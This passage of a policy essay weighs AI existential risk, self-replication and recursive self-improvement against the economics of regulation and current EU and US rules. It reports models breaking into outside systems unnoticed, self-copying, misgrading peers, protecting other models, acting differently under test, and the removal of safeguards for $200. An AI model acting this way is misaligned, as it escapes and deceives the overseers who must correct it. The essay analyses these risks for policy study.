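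The objection is right that these numbers are judgments, and the decimal in 16.2 percent comes from arithmetic on those judgments rather than from precise knowledge of the future. But a very low figure has no data behind it either. In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters with strong records gave AI about a 2 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the subject experts gave it about 9 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated how quickly AI would progress, though being wrong about mathematics doesn't show that they were wrong about extinction.

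Expert opinion can also be less independent than a large sample suggests, because researchers read the same arguments and talk to the same people. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, observes that the online debate has begun to turn tribal. If all the answers in a survey depend on one argument, they are only as reliable as that argument, however many people respond.

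The surveys are therefore good evidence that many researchers consider an existential catastrophe a real possibility, but weak evidence of how likely it is. A forecaster's reasons are usually more informative than the probability they give, because other people can check the reasons. Forecasts of intermediate steps are even more informative, because researchers can measure whether AI systems replicate, hide faults or speed up research long before anyone could know the final outcome.

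### Whether there is a path to extinction

Critics object that nobody has described, step by step, how AI would kill everyone. Even *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, which takes the danger seriously, finds that most accounts of extinction are vague and rely on abstract reasoning.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, argues that the accounts that do name a cause are not really about AI. Suppose a criminal uses AI to design a virus that could kill everyone. The direct danger is the virus, and whether such a virus is possible is a question for biologists. If it is, somebody might eventually design it without AI, so people who fear it should ask for better public health. Similarly, if a swarm of AI agents launches nuclear weapons, the direct danger is the weapons.

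This objection is right about the evidence. Tests of AI models cannot show that a virus could reach every village, and AI researchers have no special authority on that question. But timing can matter a great deal. If AI made the virus possible in 2030 instead of 2050, and effective defences would have been ready in 2040, AI would have caused the catastrophe in any ordinary sense. An AI system could also keep working after the release, for example by disrupting vaccine production, which neither a virus nor a bomb can do on purpose.

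Some people reply that nobody can predict exactly how a more capable opponent would win. A bank's security team can't list every way a skilled thief might get in, and it doesn't treat reaching the end of its list as proof that the vault is safe. Similarly, being unable to describe how an AI would win is only weak evidence of safety. But the reply provides no evidence of danger, since it would apply equally well to any imaginary opponent. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent needs other evidence for that estimate.

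### Intelligence and physical power

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that intelligence alone does not let one species wipe out another. A species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. They thought none of these applied to AI, because people supply its electricity and chips, AI cannot physically hunt anyone, and people decide how much energy it uses.

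An AI that wiped out humanity would also lose the people who mine the metals, build the chip factories and repair the power lines it depends on. Richards and colleagues expected a superintelligent system to understand this and keep people alive. Robots would have to take over the whole supply chain before AI could do without people. That would take a long time, and each major step would give people a chance to intervene. Richards and colleagues therefore considered extinction by a rogue AI possible but extremely unlikely, and not a priority on the level of pandemics or nuclear war.

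One of Richards and colleagues' own examples suggests the opposite. In the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, plants spread across the land and changed the atmosphere, which may have helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species. They use this to show that intelligence is not what matters, but it also suggests that a process can spread, sustain itself and destroy most species without any intention of harming them. However, the plants had millions of years to change a whole planet, and an AI system would still need some physical way to do the same.

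An AI system's need for human labour protects people only if the system plans ahead. A reckless system might damage the power grid it runs on, just as a deadly virus kills the patients it depends on. The damage would probably shut the system down and limit the harm, but perhaps too late for many people. The opportunities to intervene also help only if people take them, and competing companies have reasons to automate the next step anyway.

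Dependence offers much less protection against disempowerment. Benthall quotes Hinton's advice to ask a chicken what it is like not to be the most intelligent species. People depend on chickens for food, so they raise billions of them, but the chickens have no say in how they live. An AI system that needed human workers would have a reason to keep them alive but would not need to let them vote.

Benthall replies that people are varied and resilient, and that AI has weak points people could sabotage, such as its supplies of energy and parts. Benthall adds that anyone predicting domination should say who would pay to run the systems. These are good questions that researchers could investigate. Companies and governments already pay to run AI because it is useful to them, and they would probably continue during a gradual loss of control, at least until the harm became obvious. A system that openly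 turned against people would have to find its own money, electricity and spare parts.

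## Why the distinction changes the case for regulation

Nobody knows how likely an existential catastrophe from AI is, but governments still have to decide when to act. They can regulate before any harm occurs (ex ante), for example through licences and compulsory tests, or afterwards (ex post), for example by making a company pay for the damage it caused. Waiting works reasonably well for most technologies because people can repair the damage from early accidents and learn from them, but it works badly if the damage from the first serious accident keeps growing and weakens the people who would have to repair it.

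### What financial regulators rely on

Regulators already have tools for ordinary systemic risk, and most of them make a crisis easier to survive. A capital buffer lets a bank absorb losses, as Bank B's $3 million did when Bank A failed. A stress test checks whether a bank would survive a hypothetical shock such as a deep recession. A circuit breaker halts trading in a share once its price moves too far. The biggest banks must issue long-term debt that regulators can write down, so that investors bear the losses and the bank can fail in an orderly way. A central bank can lend to sound banks that have run short of cash.

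In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) think such tools would probably still work once AI is widespread in finance, if regulators adjusted them. Banks might need more cash because depositors could withdraw their money faster. Circuit breakers might have to cover more markets and trigger more often, probably with the help of AI, and central banks might have to lend faster and to more kinds of institution.

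Cecchetti and colleagues add, however, that dependence on a few AI providers, or on models that all behave alike, may require changes beyond the current rules for banks. The providers are not financial institutions, so EU financial regulators have no direct authority over them. They also concede in a footnote that future AI could change the financial system so much that authorities would need an entirely new approach.

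Mendonca and Baily (2026), in *Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement*, argue that none of the tools regulators adopted after 2008 transfers directly to AI. Regulators can put a value on a bank's assets, whereas an AI system depends on training data, weights and computing power. Mendonca and Baily would instead adapt the reasoning behind those tools. Regulators would identify the AI providers, cloud platforms and chipmakers that the financial system cannot do without. Instead of holding extra capital, an essential provider would have to show that it has backups and that its customers could switch to another provider. Financial firms would have to show that they could cope if a major cloud provider failed or the supply of chips stopped.

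The following table extends these ideas to AI more generally.

| Tool in finance | Possible equivalent for AI | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Capital buffer | Spare capacity and a second provider | The loss has a limit |
| Stress test | Simulated failure of a major provider | Regulators can imagine the failure |
| Circuit breaker | Automatic pause | The system obeys the pause |
| Orderly failure | Moving customers to another provider | The other provider still works |
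| Emergency lending | Emergency computing power and staff | The rescuer is stronger than the crisis |

If a software error takes down an AI provider's service, all five conditions probably hold. A bank can switch to its second provider until the first fixes the error. If the service goes down because an AI agent is copying itself from one data centre to another, the second provider may have the same problem by the time the bank needs it.

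A bigger buffer helps much less against a growing process than against a cascade. A cascade's expected total is limited, so a large enough buffer can usually absorb it. But if a growing process doubles losses every week, a buffer ten times as large lasts only about three weeks longer. That extra time could help, but only if someone uses it to stop the process.

### The cost of acting early and the cost of waiting

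Suppose a government can prevent a possible harm by acting now, at a cost of C. If it waits, there is a probability p that the harm begins. The government then has to pay C anyway, and it also suffers part of the loss, L. If e is the share of the loss that people can still avoid once the harm has begun, the expected cost of waiting is

p(C + (1 − e)L).

The table shows the result when C is 5, L is 1,000 and p is 1 percent.

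| Share of the loss still avoidable (e) | Cost of acting early | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.05 |
| 50% | 5 | 5.05 |
| 20% | 5 | 8.05 |
| 0% | 5 | 10.05 |

Waiting is better when people can still avoid 80 percent of the loss, but acting early is better when they can avoid none. The biased hiring model belongs near the top of the table, and an AI system that had spread to computers its developer could not reach would be nearer the bottom. The probability and the potential loss are the same in every row, so a government that ranked risks only by those two numbers would treat both cases alike.

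The example also shows how much evidence of danger a government needs to justify acting early. When e is 80 percent, acting early is cheaper only if the chance of harm is above about 2.4 percent, but a chance of 0.5 percent is enough when e is zero.

In a self-perpetuating process, e falls over time. Suppose a response in the first month could avoid 80 percent of the loss, but a response after seven months could avoid only 20 percent. A government that counted on a quick response would put the cost of waiting at 2.05, but the true cost would be 8.05 if it took seven months to notice the problem. Such a delay is realistic, since Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that one of its models had broken into outside systems in January.

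The calculation assumes that the early rule works. If the rule had only a 40 percent chance of preventing the harm and e were zero, the government would pay 5 and still face 60 percent of the cost of waiting, for a total of about 11, so it would have done better to wait. A government that waits may also learn how to write a better rule, or discover that the danger was not real.

C must include the benefits people lose while a rule is in force, such as earlier access to new medicines. If C were 12 instead of 5, waiting would lead to a smaller loss even with e at zero. Irreversible harm therefore strengthens the case for acting early but does not settle it.

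### Why liability is not enough

A company that has to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be careful. Liability often works better than detailed rules, because the company usually knows more about its products than a regulator does. In 1984 the legal economist Steven Shavell pointed out that liability works badly when the company cannot afford to pay for all the damage or when it might never be sued.

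Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, and it could remove the risk by spending $5 billion on safety. The spending would prevent an average of $100 billion in damage. But the company can't lose more than the $100 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it comes out $4 billion ahead on average by not spending the money. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller accidents, but no insurer could pay out $10 trillion.

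The threat of a lawsuit is even weaker when the disaster is existential. If everyone is dead, no court can award damages. If people have permanently lost control of their institutions, a court might still exist but have no power to enforce its judgments. A company that thinks ahead would therefore treat its liability for these outcomes as zero.

Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, also raise practical problems. Courts are often overworked, it can be hard to trace harm from AI to whoever was at fault, and a penalty may come late and be too small to deter anyone. For example, the victims of a self-replicating agent might have to work out who released a model that has since spread through several countries and changed its own instructions.

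The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed partly solving this problem by awarding very high damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In the example above, suppose the company's carelessness also has a 20 percent chance of causing a minor accident. If a court would then order it to pay $25 billion, its expected penalty is $5 billion, enough to make the safety spending worthwhile. The company could afford to pay, and the court would still exist to enforce the order. However, the court would have to estimate how close the accident had come to a catastrophe, and the method would not deter carelessness that is likely to cause a catastrophe without causing a smaller accident first.

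Cecchetti and colleagues suggest requiring AI providers to keep some of their own money at stake, as hedge-fund managers often do. They note that this would need much clearer law on who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. The requirement would also share the main weakness of liability, because a company can only stake what it owns.

### Decisions that nobody can reverse

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible decision has a hidden drawback when better information is on its way. They were writing about the environment, where a developer can build on a wilderness later but can't restore it once it has been built on.

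The same reasoning applies to publishing an AI model's weights. Suppose publication has a 90 percent chance of bringing benefits worth 10 and a 10 percent chance of causing harm worth 60. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, so publishing today looks worthwhile. But suppose a year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the benefits from 10 to 9. By waiting, and publishing only if the model proved safe, the developer would get an expected value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is 5.1 more than from publishing today.

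The answer changes if the developer can withdraw the model. If a quick withdrawal would limit the harm to 5, publishing today is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, which is better than waiting. But a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and the model's safeguards may not last either. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a model that cost Meta an estimated $5 million to train. The model then gave step-by-step advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus, although following such advice is harder than obtaining it.

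A decision can also be irreversible in practice even when reversing it is physically possible. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of technologies so embedded in society that people's lives depend on them. Nuclear weapons are another example, because even if governments dismantled every warhead, they would still have to plan for someone building a new one.

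In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman made a related argument about very unlikely climate disasters, which cost-benefit analysis often leaves out. If each tenfold increase in damage makes a disaster twenty times less likely, each larger size of disaster adds half as much to the expected loss as the one before, and leaving out the largest makes little difference. But if each tenfold increase makes a disaster only five times less likely, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail, each larger size adds twice as much, and the largest disasters dominate the total.

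Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions, society should be willing to pay an unlimited amount to reduce a fat-tailed risk. Other economists, including William Nordhaus, replied that the result depends heavily on those assumptions. Fat tails still help explain why growth matters. When R is well below 1, long chains of failures are extremely rare, so the tail is thin. An R above 1 makes very large losses much more likely.

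### Adopting AI gradually

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes each sector that adopts it more productive but might cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. The technology appears safer the longer it goes without a disaster.

"Regulating Transformative Technologies", by Acemoglu and Lensman, finds that society should adopt a transformative technology slowly at first and then faster. If the potential damage rises with the technology's productivity, society may need to adopt a more productive technology more slowly, because a disaster would destroy more. Without regulation, companies adopt too quickly because they receive the profits but bear only part of the damage.

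Joshua Gans reached a different conclusion in 2025 by changing the assumption about how society learns of the danger. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, this information arrives over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans pointed out that people often discover a technology's harms only by using it. Slow adoption then slows learning, and it may be better to adopt AI quickly and respond to problems as they appear. This argument is stronger when adoption is reversible.

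Both arguments can be right about different harms. A hospital that wants to know whether an AI system confuses its nurses has to let nurses use it, and it can stop if the trial goes badly. Nobody should release an AI system on the public internet to find out whether it can spread uncontrollably, but researchers can learn part of the answer from controlled tests like Palisade Research's.

### Regulating AI as a technology

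Arbel and colleagues want governments to regulate AI "systemically", with rules for the technology as a whole, including its design and training, rather than separate rules for each use in hiring, lending or medicine. A general-purpose model has too many uses for a regulator to police them all, and others can connect it to tools its developer never considered. Under a licensing system, a company would need approval before developing a new AI system or applying one in a new setting.

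Some mistakes happen before anyone uses a model. Arbel and colleagues cite an accident at OpenAI in which a programming error reversed the training goal, so the model learned to write whatever people rated worst. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. The accident did no serious harm, but it shows why Arbel and colleagues want oversight during training. With a far more capable model, the same error might be much harder to correct.

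They do not think a large-scale AI disaster is likely, but they argue that nobody can reliably estimate its probability. Governments should therefore, in their view, follow a maximin strategy, choosing the policy whose worst plausible outcome is least bad. If the worst result of regulation is slower growth and the worst result of leaving AI alone is extinction, maximin favours regulation. They draw on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

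Maximin doesn't require exact probabilities, but someone still has to judge which worst outcomes are plausible enough to count. Without that limit, a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster would be enough to ban a technology that saved millions of lives.

Arbel and colleagues also argue that AI development can go slowly now and speed up later if AI proves safer than expected. Governments could also relax the rules if an asteroid threatened the Earth and only advanced AI could deflect it. They reject the objection that this might leave too little time, because they think a small gain in readiness for an uncertain threat cannot justify leaving AI unregulated.

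### Precaution has risks of its own

Sunstein is also one of the best-known critics of precaution in its simple form. A rule against taking any risk would also forbid regulation, because regulation creates risks too. A country that banned nuclear power might burn more coal. One that delayed AI might go without a vaccine it needed, or leave the most powerful systems to a less careful rival.

Delay can do irreversible harm. If AI would save 100,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research, a one-year delay would lead to 100,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by one in 80,000. Some people will easily believe that a delay could achieve a reduction that small. Critics can answer that nobody can tell one in 80,000 from zero, and that almost any restriction would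 pass such a test.

How much delay is worth also depends on how well off people are. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarises economic research in which a society gives up some growth for a better chance of survival as it gets richer. As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them, but their lives are worth at least as much to them as before. By the same reasoning, delay harms poor countries the most.

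The mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that any modern society could successfully prohibit a technology, and thought people would have to adapt as they went along. *The Returns to Science* replies that if powerful AI is close, even a few years of working on safer technologies before dangerous ones could be very valuable. This aim is more modest than prohibition, and it makes the case for a delay depend on what people do with the time.

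Regulation could also concentrate power. If a licence costs $20 million, that is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 40 percent for a start-up that takes in $50 million. The start-up might give up, leaving the large company with one fewer competitor. A government that decides who may build AI also gains a power it could abuse, for instance by denying licences to companies that criticise it. Both effects could worsen the loss of public influence known as gradual disempowerment.

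### The case for resilience

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. They mainly recommend resilience against catastrophic risks, meaning the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. They warn that drastic policies designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be normal technology.

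A year later they set out the drawbacks of such policies in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have partly succeeded because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and freely available models are only months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, governments would have to control which models, and perhaps which research, people could publish. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train a model, the whole defence could fail at once.

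Kapoor and Narayanan point out that governments have overreacted to new technology before. The United States restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping.

They prefer the approach that worked against computer worms. Companies improved their operating systems, released patches faster and paid people who reported security flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match have been free for years, and defenders have benefited from them. Against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

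Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience is hard to build. Fifteen-year-olds once brought down some of the internet's biggest websites, and many hospitals, schools and power grids still have weak defences. Resilience also requires many organisations to work together, which they admit the US government does badly.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence and say it must become central. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research, and they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. Their views are closer to those of people who want early rules than the phrase "normal technology" suggests.

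RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* adds a strategic reason to invest in resilience. If AI accidents keep recurring, countries that cope well could overtake countries that developed AI first, because even a modest advantage in resilience could compound. This holds as long as a country can recover from each accident before the next one.

### Whether resilience would hold

In the numerical example, investing in resilience means paying to raise e. Suppose e is 20 percent, so that waiting costs 8.05. If spending 1 on better defences raised e to 80 percent, the total cost of waiting would fall to 3.05, and early restrictions costing 5 would no longer be worthwhile. But if the process also weakened the new defences, so that e rose only to 30 percent, the total would be 8.05, the same as without the spending.

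Kapoor and Narayanan have good evidence that resilience works against people who misuse technology. Hackers and terrorists rarely control the tools that defenders use. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that misaligned AI might control those tools. If the AI systems defending a power grid have the same hidden fault as the ones attacking it, investing in more of them does not help. The essay describes a scenario in which China and the United States rely on misaligned AI systems to defend against each other, and the systems make a deal instead.

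That scenario is fiction, but a few experiments point to a weaker version of the problem. Some models gave false answers when grading other models, and some acted to keep other models running. A defence that combined several unrelated AI systems with people and physical controls would be more reliable, because one fault would be less likely to disable all of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change. If companies take years to rely on a new system, people have time to find its faults while the damage is small, which keeps e high. The AI Futures Project replies that the fastest adopters matter most, and that AI companies use their own new models at once. Slow adoption by hospitals, for example, would not slow down a company that was using AI to build better AI.

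There may also be no early accident to learn from. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that AI could quietly start to automate its own research inside a laboratory. It compares this to the evolution of human brains, which are about four times the size of chimpanzees' but otherwise similar, so nobody could have predicted from the brains alone that humans would reach the Moon. The comparison is a reason to expect surprises, but developers can also test what a model does at each stage. These tests may mislead them, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

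People who disagree about the danger also disagree about how to treat uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, because more research might show that the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project compares this view to that of some commentators in early March 2020, who thought a global pandemic too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions. It says that people who are very uncertain should not act as if they were certain of safety.

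They are right about that, and they acknowledge that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. But the pandemic is an imperfect comparison. By March 2020, epidemiologists could count cases and see them multiplying. Nobody has a comparable count of self-replicating AI outside the laboratory.

The law professor Paul Ohm, who reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell in June 2026, largely accepts their view of AI but thinks they rely too much on resilience. He would rather address the concentration of power in a few technology companies, whose investors profit from the developments that could cause runaway harm. Resilience might work against that aim. In a slide presentation also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan advised policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion". Wider use of AI would give more people experience in managing it,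 but it could also make more of society dependent on it.

### Which decisions need rules in advance

A government could leave harms that people can easily undo, such as errors in sorting job applications, mostly to courts and existing regulators, and set rules in advance for decisions that would be hard to reverse. Examples of such decisions are publishing the weights of a highly capable model, letting AI run research that people can't pause, and giving AI control of a power grid with no manual backup.

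Some early rules would make other mistakes easier to correct. A requirement to keep manual controls on a power grid raises e for any failure of the grid's software, whether the cause is a misaligned AI, a hacker or a storm. It costs money every year but does not stop anyone from developing AI. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends measures of this kind, which either cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research and its dangers never arrive. They should also not penalise the more careful laboratories or create powers that someone is likely to misuse.

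Easy measures may not be enough if the danger is real. The AI Futures Project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on many of them, including transparency rules and incident reporting, but expects harder choices to follow. Ohm argues that people who think AI is unlike any earlier technology should have to prove it. That is fair, but the amount of proof required should depend on how much of the harm people could still undo. Nobody has measured how much could be undone for any of the processes that might threaten humanity's future, so governments have to estimate it along with the probability of harm.

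## What current law and company policy cover

No law specifically addresses self-perpetuating risk. The European Union and three US states regulate the developers of frontier models, and some of their rules apply to AI that improves AI, copies itself or resists correction. Most of these rules require companies to assess and report dangers. Proposals to slow the process itself are newer, and none has become law.

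### The EU's definition of systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from a model to the products that other companies build on it. The definition does not depend on whether the harm keeps itself going or whether anyone can reverse it.

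Capabilities count as high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, as Carey (2025) explains in *Regulating Uncertainty*. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can classify models below the threshold as posing one. Developers of models classified this way must test them, protect them against theft, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

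Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, gives examples of systemic risks. It is not binding, but it helps courts interpret the Act. The examples include models that make copies of themselves, models that train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The list therefore covers three of the four processes behind self-perpetuating risk, leaving out only competition and dependence. Another example is an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city", an entire field of activity or an entire community. That fits a large cascade better than a process that never stops growing, but the list is open-ended and does not exclude anything larger.

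The threshold may miss some of the models that could spread most easily. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in Palisade Research's demonstration, has 27 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. If the developer used 36 trillion tokens, as it did for the earlier Qwen3, training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. The Commission could add such a model to the category, but only if it judged the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and a model can copy itself without being that capable.

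A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed for the same result falls each year to one-sixth of the previous year's level. At that rate, a model that takes 5 × 10^25 operations to train this year would take about 8 × 10^24 next year, so an equally capable model would fall below the threshold. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, also objects that such rules are based on the assumption that better models come from bigger training runs, while companies increasingly get results by letting models reason for longer when people use them. The Commission can change the threshold, but it would have to do so repeatedly.

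### The code of practice

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, spells out how developers can show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists self-replication, self-improvement, deception and resistance to changes in goals among its possible sources.

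Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The promise covers development as well as release, so in principle it could stop a company from letting a dangerous model do AI research. But each company sets its own standard for acceptable risk, and Carey objects that the Act leaves key decisions about systemic risk to the companies it regulates.

The code also requires signatories to report a serious security breach within five days of learning about it. Such breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of the break-ins by its models, so a short deadline does little good without monitoring that detects breaches.

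### One model at a time

Hacker and colleagues criticise the Act's definition because it ties systemic risk to the capabilities of individual models and leaves out how models interact with each other, with platforms and with institutions. For example, if ten banks use trading models from ten small developers, and all ten models sell when prices fall, together they could start a fire sale. None of the models is among the most advanced, so these rules do not require anyone to assess their joint effect. Carey finds a similar gap between a model and the products that use it. A product can turn a model's systemic risk into real harm and still escape close oversight, unless its use is on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses.

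This narrowness suits some self-perpetuating risks better than ordinary systemic risk. A single model can start copying itself or designing its successor, and its developer can test for those abilities before anyone else has access. In the fire sale, by contrast, there is no single model to test.

The approach works less well when growth depends on a model's surroundings. In Hu and colleagues' formula for cheating among coding agents, the reproduction ratio, R, is proportional to the number of examples each agent sees. If R is 0.4 with two examples, it is 2 with ten. Two companies could therefore run the same model and get the same result from testing it alone, but only the company whose agents see ten examples would have a growing problem.

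The definition barely covers competition and dependence, since both can grow while every model works as intended. The Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, provide for human oversight of each system. This oversight could help preserve human skills in that work, but it does not limit how many decisions a society hands over to AI.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

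California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that rules may lock in bad policies if written too early and leave people exposed if written too late, so the state lets companies choose their own safety practices, checks their claims and collects evidence for later laws. The paper adds that California still needs a response to recursive self-improvement.

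SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight, and to send the state regular summaries. Rules about product releases would miss these risks, because a company could use a model for AI research for months without selling it.

The law's definitions are narrow, however. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a gradual loss of human influence does not count. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A developer might not have to report an AI system that had spread to 10,000 computers without hurting anyone, unless the system had also deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The system could be much harder to remove by the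 time it did hurt someone.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer. If Kaplan counts operations as the law does, those models fall outside the definition, although a company that has trained at least one model above the threshold still has some duties.

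New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its requirements are similar to California's, but the deadline for reporting serious incidents is 72 hours instead of 15 days. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A population of AI copies that doubled every five days would grow by about half in 72 hours and eightfold in 15 days.

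Illinois has passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, defends all three laws, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a good argument for starting with transparency, but these laws mostly give officials information. If the process is growing, officials also need the power to act on that information.

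### Federal measures

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set national rules and, for three years, stop states from regulating the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". In December, Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported that the bill was still a draft.

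Three years could be a long time to wait for stronger rules, because in the worked example of recursive self-improvement with r at 2, AI becomes 32 times as capable in 34 months. The ban on state rules would matter less if the federal law were strong, but if it were weak, nobody could fill the gaps. Dario Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed and to leave existing liability in place. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees on both points.

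On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor might well find a hidden fault or an unsafe research project, but the accord gives nobody the power to make the company fix it. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026).

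### Thresholds for autonomous research

Other proposals are meant to identify the point at which AI research becomes dangerous. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, April 2025) sets out two thresholds that came out of a workshop with 20 participants from several countries.

A company crosses the lower threshold when losing its AI agents would hurt its software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. At that point, it should still understand how it trains and tests its systems and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.

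The higher threshold concerns AI agents that could quickly, perhaps within a year, become able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would need help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Before that point, companies should tell their governments about new catastrophic risks and secure their software against theft, including theft by their own AI systems. Clymer and colleagues note that progress may never reach this threshold.

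Even the lower threshold is hard to measure. Kwa's central estimate is that AI multiplies each Anthropic researcher's output by about 2.5. If so, removing the AI would cut output by 60 percent, more than the roughly 50 percent lost by laying off half the staff. By that test, Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold. But Anthropic estimates that Claude led only 26 percent of its research in August, well short of automating most of it. A regulator would have to choose between these measures, and both depend on the company's own data.

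Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so crossing one has no legal effect. They still recommend preparing early, because most of the safety practices take more than two years to put in place.

### Red lines and limits on autonomy

In 2024, scientists from several countries, including Turing Award winners, proposed as a red line that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as meaningful approval. An engineer might click "approve" on 500 training runs a day without understanding any of them.

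The same problem affects self-replication. Palisade's researchers approved their demonstration but did not help the model once it had started. If the red line is about what a system can do, at least one freely available model has already crossed it, though only against deliberately weak targets. The other possible red line is unapproved copying on real computers, and no confirmed case of that is known. A rule about ability is more useful for prevention because a developer can test for the ability before release, but someone would have to decide how well defended the test's target machines should be.

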